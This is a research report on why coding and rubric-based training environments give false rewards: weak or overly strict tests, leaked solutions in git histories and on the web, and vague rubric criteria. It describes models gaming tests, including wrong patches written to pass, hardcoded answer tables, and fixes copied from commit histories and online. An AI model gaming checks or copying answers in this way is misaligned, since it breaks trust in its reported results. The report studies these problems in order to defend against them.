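A detail missing from the instructions can make a test reject correct work. One task asked for the names of installed Mac applications. The models followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample", and no model passed. The engineers added a sentence to the instructions about removing the suffix and left the hidden test unchanged. All five systems in the comparison then solved the task. Of 27 repaired instructions that the team examined, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier configuration had failed, and all the leading systems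 now solve 15 of those 18.

| Review | Tasks examined | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 chosen at random | 93 developers, three per task | 68.3% discarded |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 flagged out of 731 | AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% of 731 broken |
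| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | The same 286 | Five engineers per task | 34.1% of 731 broken |
| SWE-Bench Pro, October 2026 | All 731 | AI audits and 23 contracted engineers | 66% repaired or discarded |

The contracted engineers corrected instructions and grading files but wrote almost no tests. Of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests, the team discarded 33 and repaired one by adding one check. One discarded task was to create a new cache, a store of recently used data, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never saved or returned anything would have passed.

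### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

People who review tests only by reading them may overlook a wrong solution that would pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had a language model write such solutions and ran them. In the first version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote several deliberately wrong patches, or sets of code changes, for each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If a patch failed, the model could use the error logs to try again in two further rounds. At least one patch passed on 14 tasks (28.6%). On R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments also based on real code repositories, the model had one attempt per task and succeeded on 4 of 16 usable tasks. The range of 25–28.5% that Zhang cites comes from the first version.

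Rajan later corrected the higher figure. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed contained the correct fix. The model had been trying to write a wrong solution and had written the right one. Excluding these tasks brings the rate down to 22.4%. Further checks show how much it depends on what counts as wrong and on who is attacking:

| What counts, and who wrote the patches | Share of the 49 tasks |
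|---|---|
| Any passing patch, first version | 28.6% |
| Excluding tasks that passed only with the correct fix | 22.4% |
| Only patches that a human reader judged to be hacks | 16.3% |
| Only patches that go wrong on inputs stated in the issue | 8.2% |
| A stronger model, shown part of the reference solution | 57% |
| The stronger model without the reference solution | 32% |

The two figures for the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, include every passing patch that behaves differently from the reference solution on some input. No person read those patches, and some may be valid alternatives. The sample also comes from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. The R2E-Gym result is even weaker evidence, because four out of 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 50%. Rajan also did not save the patches, so nobody can check whether they were wrong.

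The attack also worked on the tasks that the contracted engineers had repaired. Rajan tested 100 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt without the tests and one with them. On 23 tasks it produced a wrong patch that passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, a security option rejected only the two dangerous arguments used in the tests. Clearer instructions don't prevent this, and the engineers had added almost no tests.

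These rates apply when a model is trying to get wrong work past the tests. A policy at the start of training is usually trying to solve the task, and its wrong patches pass less often. Among 5,016 rollouts in SWE-smith, a public training set, Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes that had earned the reward (6.5%). A sample of 384 rollouts from another training set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, contained nine (2.3%). Two of those nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward. Language models made the final judgments about which fixes were wrong, and Rajan treats the counts as minimums. If training later leads the policy to search for weak tests, the attack rates become the better guide.

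### Why strict tests matter in training

Under GRPO, a test that rejects correct code also raises the advantage of any rollout that happens to pass. If sixteen rollouts all fix the pylint bug correctly, but only two happen to give their function the name the test expects, `get_annotation`, those two each get an advantage of +2.65 and the other fourteen get −0.38 each. Since all sixteen fixed the bug, the update favours the name, along with anything else that only the two passing rollouts share.

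If no rollout guesses the name the tests expect, the developer has spent compute on sixteen attempts from which the policy learns nothing. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, poor-quality tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved. The tests came from GitHub pull requests. Some checked functions unrelated to the prompt, and others treated a spelling mistake in the original program's output as the correct answer.

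Models sometimes get hidden details right. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the prompt never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name, the Django version that introduced it, and a note that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model had probably learned the name from Django's public documentation.

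The scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that there were other cases like this. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, although OpenAI's agents considered only 72.6% of them sound. Even a model that passed every sound task and every task with low coverage would reach only 76.7%. If the agents' labels are right, a model that scored 80.3% passed at least 26 tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. It could have guessed or remembered the required details, or copied the published solution.

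Some unstated requirements are acceptable, because professional programmers often work from incomplete requests and find the missing details in neighbouring code or a project's conventions. A policy should learn to do the same, so OpenAI's agents searched each repository to see whether a competent programmer could have found the missing detail there. Training on a detail that appears nowhere in the repository rewards memory and luck rather than reading the code.

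### What this means for contractors' tests

OpenAI attributes many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro to where its tests came from. Open-source programmers write a test to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues who know what the change is supposed to do. Benchmark builders then separate the test from that discussion and attach a prompt to it. A contractor who writes the prompt, the reference solution and the tests for a single task doesn't have this problem. She wouldn't normally write tests for three bugs when her prompt describes only one, and if her tests rely on a function name, she can include it in the prompt.

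She can still forget to, because she knows her own solution when she writes the tests, and a name or format she chose arbitrarily may seem to her like part of the problem. The closest evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, for which people wrote lists of requirements based on the tests, partly to resolve ambiguities. An unstated test requirement was still the main fault in 19% of the public tasks. Those writers were describing tests that someone else had written, which may be harder than describing one's own.

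Writing the problem, solution and tests specifically for a dataset, as MBPP's crowdworkers did, offers limited protection against weak tests. Their three tests per problem still let some wrong programs pass. A professional would probably think of more cases if the vendor allowed enough time.

None of these audits measured how often contractors' own training tests are wrong, and the results vary too much between benchmarks to give an estimate. The attack that succeeded on 23% of the sampled tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 succeeded on 8% in DeepSWE 1.1 and 3% in Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests command-line work. A vendor could measure its own rate fairly cheaply. Rajan spent about $6 on model fees for the first audit of SWE-bench Verified, far less than the price of a single commissioned task.

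## Answers that reach the model through the task

Answer leakage is any way the model can get the reference solution, or the grader's expected results, without solving the task. Better tests can expose wrong code, but they can't show whether the model worked out correct code or copied it.

Suppose the contractor with the hotel-booking bug commits her fix before an engineer packages the repository as an environment. The engineer restores the broken function, but the repository still contains her fixed version. A model that finds that version during a rollout can submit it unchanged. Her code handles leap years and every other case correctly, so it passes her tests and would pass any fair test added later.

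When the policy uses a leaked solution, a passing result is a false positive even though the code is correct, because the policy didn't do the work the task was supposed to reward. *The Verification Horizon* points out that tests run on the final state of the repository and don't show how the code got there. To find that out, a reviewer needs a record of the rollout, including the commands the policy ran and the pages it opened. If the tests leak instead, the policy may write code that passes only those tests, which new tests can catch.

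GRPO rewards copying as strongly as repair. If two of sixteen rollouts copy the fix and two of the other fourteen repair the bug themselves, all four pass and get an advantage of +1.73. The average advantage is therefore +1.73 for copying but −0.25 for honest attempts, because twelve of those fourteen fail.

### Later versions left in the repository

The version-control system Git stores successive versions of a project as commits. To turn an old bug into a task, a builder goes back to the commit before the fix. Unless she also deletes the later commits, the fix remains on disk. In the training environments that *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes, the main branch typically contained thousands of commits made after the version the model was working on, and the model could read these commits without a network connection.

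In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe several ways the fix was left where the model could find it, which they discovered while training a model on 147 environments at the company General Reasoning. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included their projects' full histories. In 519 of 2,698 tasks from the MiMo coding environment, the finished implementation was still on the main branch. SWE-smith had introduced each bug as an uncommitted edit, so undoing the edit restored the correct code. Most of these collections draw on open-source projects, so the findings don't show how often vendors' contractors leave a fix behind.

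SWE-Bench Pro had the same fault. VentureBeat reports on an audit by Datacurve, a startup with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks, and a language model reviewed the results. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 each took the fix from the repository's history in more than 12% of rollouts. These rollouts made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never took the fix from the history, and the Gemini models did so in about 1% of rollouts. Each model had roughly 90 rollouts, so 12% is about eleven cases, too few to say much about the difference between the two Claude models.

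Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June 2026. According to The Decoder, it did so because some models had copied solutions from commit histories. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists the removal without a reason. DeepSWE replaced the benchmark, and OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

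Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The low score fits Datacurve's finding that GPT-5.5 didn't copy from the history, but overly strict tests could also have contributed to it. The new ranking therefore doesn't measure how much copying had helped Codex's competitors. A month later, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, citing faulty prompts and tests rather than copied fixes.

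### Solutions on the open web

Deleting a repository's history doesn't hide a fix that is also public online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells coding agents. A model reviewed 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. According to the review, Opus 4.8 found the published fix online in 57% of attempts and searched the repository's history for it in 9%. In 63% of the successful attempts, it had retrieved the fix.

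Cursor then sealed the history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain warns that the size of these drops depends on the prompt, and that telling the model to work without stopping made it try to retrieve answers more often.

Opus 4.8's score fell only 14 points when the environment was sealed. If 63% of its passes, or about 55% of all tasks, used the published fix, it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without the fix. Some of the lost points may also come from tasks with unstated requirements, since its score was well above the 76.7% ceiling that OpenAI's labels imply in the open environment and below it in the sealed one.

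Zarov and colleagues saw their policy switch during training from finding answers in later commits to fetching them over the network. After they removed the later commits, 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions in one audit fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. On another training set, SWE-rebench V2, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

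Blocking the obvious websites may still leave copies of the solution elsewhere. Package registries, which programmers use to install software libraries, can also supply a later release of the project the model is supposed to repair. Jain describes one attempt in which the model found a copy of the benchmark itself, with the hidden tests and the reference solution.

Models also search for answers in tasks other than ordinary programming. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), a system wrote mathematical proofs that a program could check. It made 425 requests to public code-hosting sites across 26 of 86 audited tasks. The environment blocked them all, so nobody knows whether any would have returned a solution.

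### Test files, answer keys and feedback

A model can receive part of the answer without searching for it. The most common fault in the audit by Zarov and colleagues was feedback that contained part of the answer, such as the expected result, the rubric or the names of hidden tests. They fixed this in 60 environments, counted by code repository. In SWE-rebench V2, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests and their results. A name such as `test_february_leap_year` would reveal what the contractor had meant the model to work out. Other environments stored the test files where the model could open them.

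Some tasks need a file or program that also reveals the answers. In one environment, the policy had to write a compiler. It was given practice programs and an existing compiler, which was needed for the final steps of the build. In one rollout, the policy used the existing compiler to work out the correct output for every practice program and stored the results in a table. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch such tables, but the table still matched all 518 altered programs. The rollout scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

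The submission relied on a table rather than a working compiler, and the table failed 98.6% of the time after deeper changes to the programs. Zarov and colleagues consider using new programs for every attempt to be the complete fix. With a medical answer key, by contrast, a policy that finds and repeats the doctor's model answer still gives a medically sound answer, which meets any sensible criterion the doctor might add.

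A doctor who doesn't build the environment herself can write a careful rubric without knowing that the engineer's error messages display it.

### Prompts and rubrics that give the answer away

A prompt may contain the solution to its task. A user who reports a bug sometimes suggests the exact line to change, and a contractor who copies the report into the prompt copies the suggestion too. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes removing such answers from the task text as a separate step from cleaning the repository, since answers can remain in one after the other is cleaned.

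Adding detail to the prompt can fix an overly strict test, but it can also reveal the answer. If a contractor states the date format that her test expects but also explains which function miscounts the nights and why, she leaves the model little to do. A useful rule is to state what the finished work must do but not how to find or fix the fault.

Rubrics have a similar problem when the prompt uses their wording. The medical rubric checks whether an answer warns about correcting the acidosis too fast. If the prompt said "explain the risk of overcorrection", a policy could satisfy the judge by repeating the phrase in a vague sentence. The criterion would then measure whether the policy follows instructions, not whether it recognises the danger without being told. A developer may want that for some requests, but a doctor testing clinical judgment should leave the hint out of the prompt.

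The audit by Zarov and colleagues had no separate category for this kind of overlap, but it included a related case from chemistry. The policy had to propose starting materials for making a given molecule, and a program scored their structural similarity to the correct ones. Because a molecule resembles the materials that go into it, repeating the molecule from the prompt scored 0.67. Genuine attempts that were wrong averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

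### How often a policy used leaked answers in training

*The Verification Horizon* reports how often the Qwen Team's model Qwen-Turbo used these routes on training tasks whose tests came from GitHub pull requests. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and disabled the network where a task didn't need it. An automated review then labelled the model's behaviour. Qwen-Turbo's overall pass rate was 60.0%.

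| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking for information about the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |

Searching the cleaned histories was not associated with higher pass rates, whereas rollouts that retrieved the fix passed 12 points more often than average. These are correlations, and they may understate the benefit of a leak. If the policy searches mainly on hard tasks, its pass rate on them would have been below average without the fix.

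The team also compared an unmonitored baseline with a policy trained under a monitor. The monitor checks each rollout's record for patterns such as opening the original pull request, and a match lowers the reward. In the table below, "all passes" is the sum of the flagged and unflagged passes the team reports.

| Benchmark | All passes, unmonitored | Flagged passes, unmonitored | All passes, monitored | Flagged passes, monitored |
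|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 23.8% | 67.2% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 20.6% | 50.4% | 0.1% |

Monitoring lowered the ordinary pass rate by 7.7 points on average, but it raised the rate of unflagged passes from 40.2% to 60.5%. A developer watching only the ordinary pass rate would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse. In the unmonitored run, unflagged passes fell sharply late in training even though the model kept passing the tests.

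The 20-point rise probably overstates the gain in skill. The calculation counts every flagged pass as a failure, although the Cursor results suggest that models often look up fixes they could have written. The monitor that penalises retrieval also measures it, so passes obtained through a route it doesn't list would count as genuine. The experiment shows the effect of penalising retrieval, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the team had closed every route before training.

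### Answers learned before the task began

Contamination means that the model saw the task or its solution in earlier training. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes it from leakage, where the environment contains information that can help even a model that has memorised nothing. The study proposes running the same model with and without the later commits, keeping the working files identical. If the score consistently drops when the commits are removed, that suggests leakage. Contamination would affect both scores, because the model carries the answer in its weights.

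OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the reference solution, and a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced an original fix or exact details of a problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced one complete fix after seeing a short piece of the task description. This proves that the information was in the models, but not that they used it whenever they solved those tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced an entire fix.

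Memory can also distort tasks that have no published solution. In a cricket-betting environment built on past matches, Zarov and colleagues found that the policy won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% expected from accurate market odds. The policy may have remembered some results. For an insurance simulation, the team altered historical storm records so that the policy couldn't recognise the season.

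A contractor who invents a bug avoids most contamination, as long as nobody publishes her fix. The developer that buys her task can still contaminate it by training a model to imitate a successful transcript of the task and later using the same task for reinforcement learning, when the model has already seen a solution.

### What closing a leak costs

Programmers read a project's history to find out why someone wrote a line or when a fault appeared. Cursor deleted the whole history before each attempt, which is simple but prevents the model from using it this way. Zarov and colleagues rebuilt their repositories to remove only the commits after the task's starting point. This keeps the task closer to real work, but the builder has to find every branch, tag and leftover copy that could contain the fix.

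Removing network access causes more problems, because many tasks need it to install software or download data. The controls in *Arctic-SWE* made some SWE-bench Verified tasks impossible to grade. Zarov and colleagues instead allowed particular sites and types of request, with a separate rule for each task's own code. They also found that some of their protections blocked honest work, so measures meant to prevent false positives can cause false negatives.

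Artificial Analysis now allows internet access on two of its three coding tests and gives a score of zero to any attempt that obtained the solution. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.1, a model may read documentation, and it is not penalised for a failed search for the answer if it then does the work itself. This lets models use the internet as they normally would, but another model must read the record of every passing attempt and decide what counts as the answer.

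Blocking access during training may also affect what the model learns to try. The coding model in *SWE-Master* (2026) trained in an environment that intercepted attempts to fetch reference fixes. When the team later lifted the restriction, the model's score fell slightly. The team attributes this to the model never having learned to exploit the access, but it may also not have learned the legitimate uses of those tools.

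Even careful benchmark builders doubt that they have found every route to the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history and blocking GitHub, but warns that these fixes may be incomplete. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI developer Poolside, reports that removing the history revealed more kinds of cheating, some of which the company couldn't stop by changing the benchmark alone.

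DeepSWE avoids public fixes by using newly written tasks whose solutions never enter the original projects. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE also has hand-written tests and runs without internet access. Writing such tasks costs more than collecting old bugs, but vendors already pay contractors to do it. Because these tasks have no published fix to find, a developer could leave the network on, as long as the contractor's own solution isn't still in the repository.

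## Rubric criteria that are vague, compound or incomplete

A unit test may check the wrong thing, but it normally returns the same result for the same code. A judge has to interpret a rubric criterion, so the criterion's wording can also cause errors. A careful reader can find many of these errors before any policy trains on the rubric.

Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for a healthy adult's question about how to take paracetamol for a headache. The usual limits are 500 mg to 1 g per dose, at least four hours between doses, and 4 g in 24 hours. One answer gives these limits in a few sentences and warns that an overdose can damage the liver and that many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol. A second, much longer answer covers liver damage and every other topic in the rubric but recommends 2 g every four hours, which could add up to 12 g a day.

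| Criterion | Weight | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States how much to take and how often | 3 | met | met |
| Clearly explains the danger of taking too much | 3 | met | met |
| Warns that other remedies may contain paracetamol | 2 | met | met |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the headache persists | 2 | not met | met |

Every weight is positive, so the reward is the points earned divided by the ten available. The concise answer scores 8 out of 10 and the padded one 10 out of 10. The judge applied the rubric correctly, because the padded answer does state how much to take and how often, but the doctor never wrote down what the amount should be. In a GRPO group of just these two answers, the dangerous padded answer would get an advantage of +1 and the safe concise one −1.

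### Words that need a definition

The criterion "Clearly explains the danger" could mean that the answer uses plain words or that it describes what happens to the liver, so a judge could reasonably accept or reject the same sentence. Professionals write such criteria too. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with rubrics by 38 specialists in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, all recruited by a data vendor. One sample criterion reads "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use." Another requires the answer to round all stock prices to two decimal places, which any reader can check.

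Some criteria don't specify what the answer should do. Mahmoud and colleagues give an example from HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. The full criterion is that non-health professionals in this context have low health literacy. That describes the audience, so the judge has to guess whether the answer should use short words, define terms or do something else.

Replacing a vague word with something measurable can make a rubric worse. If the doctor changes "clearly" to "in under 100 words", every judge will agree, but a short, confusing answer will pass. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel criticizes rubrics written by people who spent an afternoon researching a profession online. For a legal contract, such a rubric might check that the contract exists, has the expected sections and falls within a word range. These criteria are precise, but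 a bad contract can meet them all. The post is a practitioner's opinion and includes no data on how common such rubrics are.

Auriel's better version checks whether the contract limits liability appropriately and whether a non-compete clause is enforceable in the relevant state. A lawyer would care about both, but "appropriately" is as undefined as "clearly", and a grader that doesn't know the law can't apply either criterion. The writer has to put her own legal knowledge into the criterion. For an employment contract in California, where non-compete clauses are generally void, she could write that the contract must not contain one.

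### Two demands in one line, or one demand in two

Suppose the doctor writes the line "warns about liver damage and advises against heavy drinking". An answer that does only one of these is half right, but the judge must mark the whole line as met or not met. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to require every part, so this answer would earn nothing for the line.

The judge's instructions make an exception for lists that follow "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. If a criterion says an answer must name the signs of liver damage, "including jaundice and confusion", an answer that names only jaundice would therefore get full credit. A doctor who wrote that criterion and considered both signs essential would not know that "including" was the wrong word unless she had seen the judge's instructions.

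Allowing partial credit as a remedy made grading less consistent in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on 101 research questions with human-written rubrics. The paper compared model judges with human graders using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives each possible verdict equal weight and reaches 1 when the two always agree. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two verdicts, and fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when judges could also choose "partially satisfied". Three verdicts are harder to match than two, which accounts for some of the fall.

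Splitting the line into two criteria avoids the problem unless the line combines facts that are safe only together. If "take up to 1 g" and "wait four hours" are separate criteria, an answer that recommends 1 g every hour still earns credit for the dose.

A rubric can also reward the same thing twice. If it gives 3 points for warning that an overdose is dangerous and 2 for warning that an overdose can damage the liver, a single sentence about liver damage earns all 5, more than the weight of either criterion. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have language models write rubrics under the rule that an answer should be able to fail any one criterion while meeting all the others. The two overdose criteria break this rule, because an answer that warns of liver damage also meets the more general one.

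Related criteria can also penalize the same mistake several times. One chemistry task in ProfBench requires the volume of alkali needed to bring a mixture of acids to a certain point, then the concentrations and acidity at that point. An error in the volume can make every later value wrong. If each value has its own criterion, the answer loses credit for each wrong value, even if the rest of the method is sound.

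### Weights and false requirements

The paracetamol rubric gives 3 points for the dose and 2 for the advice to see a doctor about a persistent headache, although a wrong dose could kill the reader. To make weights more consistent, Sharma and colleagues gave writers a scale from −5 to +5 with a description of each level. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a mandatory criterion, and an answer that fails it is fundamentally flawed. Weights from 1 to 3 are for optional qualities, and −4 or −5 is for errors that make the answer actively harmful.

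The final score is still a weighted sum, so "mandatory" criteria aren't really mandatory. An answer that fails a mandatory criterion worth 5 but meets three optional ones worth 2 each scores 6, while an answer that meets only the mandatory one scores 5. If a rubric writer thinks nothing can make up for a dangerous dose, the rubric needs a rule that sets the whole score to zero, or a negative weight as large as all the positive weights combined.

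A rubric can also require a false statement. One ProfBench criterion concerns an ylide, a reactive compound that chemists use to join carbon atoms. It requires the answer to say that the ylide forms by SN2 substitution, a reaction in which one chemical group replaces another. In the standard method, SN2 substitution produces a phosphonium salt, and a strong base then removes a proton from the salt to form the ylide. The model's answer described these two steps, and the model judge withheld credit because the second isn't a substitution.

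Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake by the judge because the human expert had marked the criterion as met, but the judge's chemistry was right. At best, the criterion is loosely worded and "ylide formation" is meant to cover both steps. Read literally, the criterion gives credit to answers that call the second step a substitution and denies it to answers that describe the step correctly. A second chemist could have caught the problem by reading that one line, without running a model.

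### What a rubric leaves out

Yang and colleagues give an example of an incomplete rubric, written by a model for a question about the capital of France. It requires only that the answer name Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Longer rubrics have the same gap whenever an answer includes a claim that no criterion covers.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rubric's weight goes to including things and how much to getting them right or leaving them out. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts from RubricHub, where the rubrics are written by language models, and then did the same for HealthBench.

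| What earns the credit | RubricHub (models) | HealthBench (physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Listing several items | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Stating a particular fact | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Giving safety advice | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All criteria for containing something** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Being free of errors | 3.6% | 7.8% |
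| Avoiding something specified | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All criteria for correctness or avoidance** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1.1% and 1.4% fitted no category. More than half of the 90.2% is weight for stating particular facts. That part should still reward accuracy, because an answer that gets one of those facts wrong should lose the credit. But if a policy adds ten further claims, only the small share of weight in the last rows rewards it for getting them right.

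HealthBench's larger share of avoidance criteria doesn't prove that physicians write more balanced rubrics than models do, because HealthBench lets writers subtract points, while every weight in the RubricHub data is positive. The model that sorted the criteria may also have misclassified some. For example, it classified a HealthBench criterion about the overlap between one skin condition and others as listing items, although the criterion requires a single statement.

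If most rubric lines reward including something, longer answers have more chances to earn points. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from two of the three systems scored somewhat higher, with correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.28. This is weak evidence that padding raises scores, because longer reports may contain more useful information. The rubrics also had negative criteria for irrelevance and verbosity.

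Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the imbalance matters because listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead. A doctor can build the first list by going through her own answer line by line, but she has to imagine the mistakes because her answer contains none. For example, paracetamol has one usual daily limit, but any larger number is wrong, and an answer can also invent a study or hide the dose among irrelevant advice.

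Reading models' answers helps rubric writers because it shows which mistakes the models make. One HealthBench criterion penalises an answer for placing a hormonal contraceptive in a non-hormonal category, a mistake that few doctors would think to list without seeing an example. In the process that Wang and colleagues describe, a reviewer approved the rubric before its writer scored the models' answers. This order makes it harder to tailor the rubric to one model, but new kinds of mistakes found in those answers can't be added unless someone reopens the rubric.

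A rubric writer can still cover mistakes she hasn't thought of. A criterion such as "recommends more than 4 g in 24 hours" covers every dose above that limit, and the judge only has to compare numbers. A broader criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", which resembles one in RubricHub, covers many more mistakes, but the judge needs medical knowledge to apply it.

### How experts are told to write criteria

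Contractors wrote ProfBench's rubrics, which makes them unusually close to the commercial work that outsiders can't see, although they were written for a benchmark and not for training. Each writer produced 15 to 60 criteria per task without help from language models, and had to justify every one. Auriel similarly recommends that writers explain how they arrived at a rubric, arguing that the explanation makes it more useful. A justification shows a reviewer what the writer meant, so the reviewer can check whether the criterion's wording matches.

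Writers and reviewers also checked each rubric against a set of rules. A judge must be able to answer each criterion with yes or no, no two criteria may overlap, and the criteria together must cover everything important in a good answer. Wang and colleagues had planned to publish a longer list of rules but left it out because some of it was confidential to the vendor.

Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of high standards, but it also shows how often well-paid specialists' first drafts fall short of those standards. The figure doesn't separate factual errors from clumsy wording, and nobody has counted the faults that remained after review.

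In the one review that ProfBench describes in detail, a physicist had written criteria that used variables defined only in earlier criteria. This is a problem in ProfBench because the judge sees the answer and a single criterion, without the question or the rest of the rubric. The judges in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues saw the question and all the criteria together, so the same criteria might have caused no trouble there. A contractor who doesn't know which arrangement the developer uses should write each criterion to stand alone.

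After review, people could apply the criteria consistently. Two more experts in the same field rescored 1,127 verdicts, and agreement among the graders was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good evidence that the wording was specific, but graders can also agree on whether an answer meets a wrong criterion.

For ResearchRubrics, one person wrote the question and the rubric, a second worked with the writer until both approved them, and a third then checked them independently. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many criteria changed. They define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or technology who is good at designing tasks, not necessarily a specialist in the subject. Writers chose subjects they knew, but someone who has never run a business could still write the rubric for a business plan, the situation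 Auriel warns about.

They also tested two ways of adding detail. Short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study, raised agreement between judges and people by 1 to 3 points out of 100 when the only verdicts were met and not met. Having a language model expand each criterion lowered it by 19 to 22 points. The model was told to write one sentence of about 100 words, with extra examples and any missing information. Those instructions encourage compound criteria, so the drop is stronger evidence against overloading a criterion than against using models to write rubrics. The human graders probably worked from the original wording, in which case the judges given the longer versions also applied requirements that the humans never considered.

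### The paracetamol rubric, rewritten

The doctor can replace "how much" with numbers, remove "clearly", and add a line for dangerous advice. The new line would apply to a third invented answer, which gives all the correct limits and every warning but then recommends 2 g every four hours if the pain is severe.

| Criterion | Weight | Concise | Padded | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a single dose of 500 mg to 1 g | 3 | met | not met | met |
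| Says to wait at least four hours between doses | 1 | met | met | met |
| Gives a maximum of 4 g in 24 hours | 2 | met | not met | met |
| Says that an overdose can damage the liver | 2 | met | met | met |
| Warns that other remedies may contain paracetamol | 1 | met | met | met |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the headache persists | 1 | not met | met | met |
| Recommends amounts that exceed 4 g in 24 hours | −10 | avoided | present | present |

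The absolute weights sum to 20. The concise answer earns 9 points for its content and 10 for avoiding the dangerous advice, so it scores 19/20 (0.95). The padded answer falls from a perfect score to 5/20 (0.25).

Exact numbers alone would have put the concise answer ahead of the padded one, by 9 points to 5. But the contradictory answer would have scored 10 out of 10, because it meets all six positive criteria. With the negative criterion, it scores 0.5. An empty answer would also score 0.5, because it avoids the dangerous advice, so no answer that includes this advice can score higher than an empty one.

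The negative line partly overlaps with the positive ones, so a dose that is too high loses credit twice. The doctor wants this because a dangerous dose is worse than a missing one. The rubric would still give full marks to an answer that includes all the right numbers but recommends taking the tablets with alcohol, and its limits are too high for people who need a lower dose, such as some patients with liver disease.

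### Why a list is easier to repair than a score

A developer could instead have a judge rate each answer from 1 to 10. But if the padded answer got a 10, the doctor wouldn't know what to change. With the rubric, she can trace the undeserved points to the first line and rewrite it. The judge then has to grade only the rewritten line, because its verdicts on the others still stand. A specialist who never met the rubric's writer can also find and fix a faulty line, as the ylide criterion shows.

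With an overall rating, a judge that knows the usual dose might still mark the padded answer down, even if nobody had listed the error. A rubric can keep some of this protection by including a general criterion for medical accuracy, and a reviewer can see how much that criterion counts toward the score.

Line-by-line correction requires someone with the right knowledge to read each criterion. ProfBench has about 31 criteria per task, so 1,000 such tasks would have about 31,000. Its writers spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including scoring three answers. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1,000 to $2,000 before paying any reviewer, while Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the full price of a training task at no more than $2,000. Many rubrics sold for training therefore probably get much less attention than ProfBench's did.

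## Disagreement among rubric writers and how it is settled

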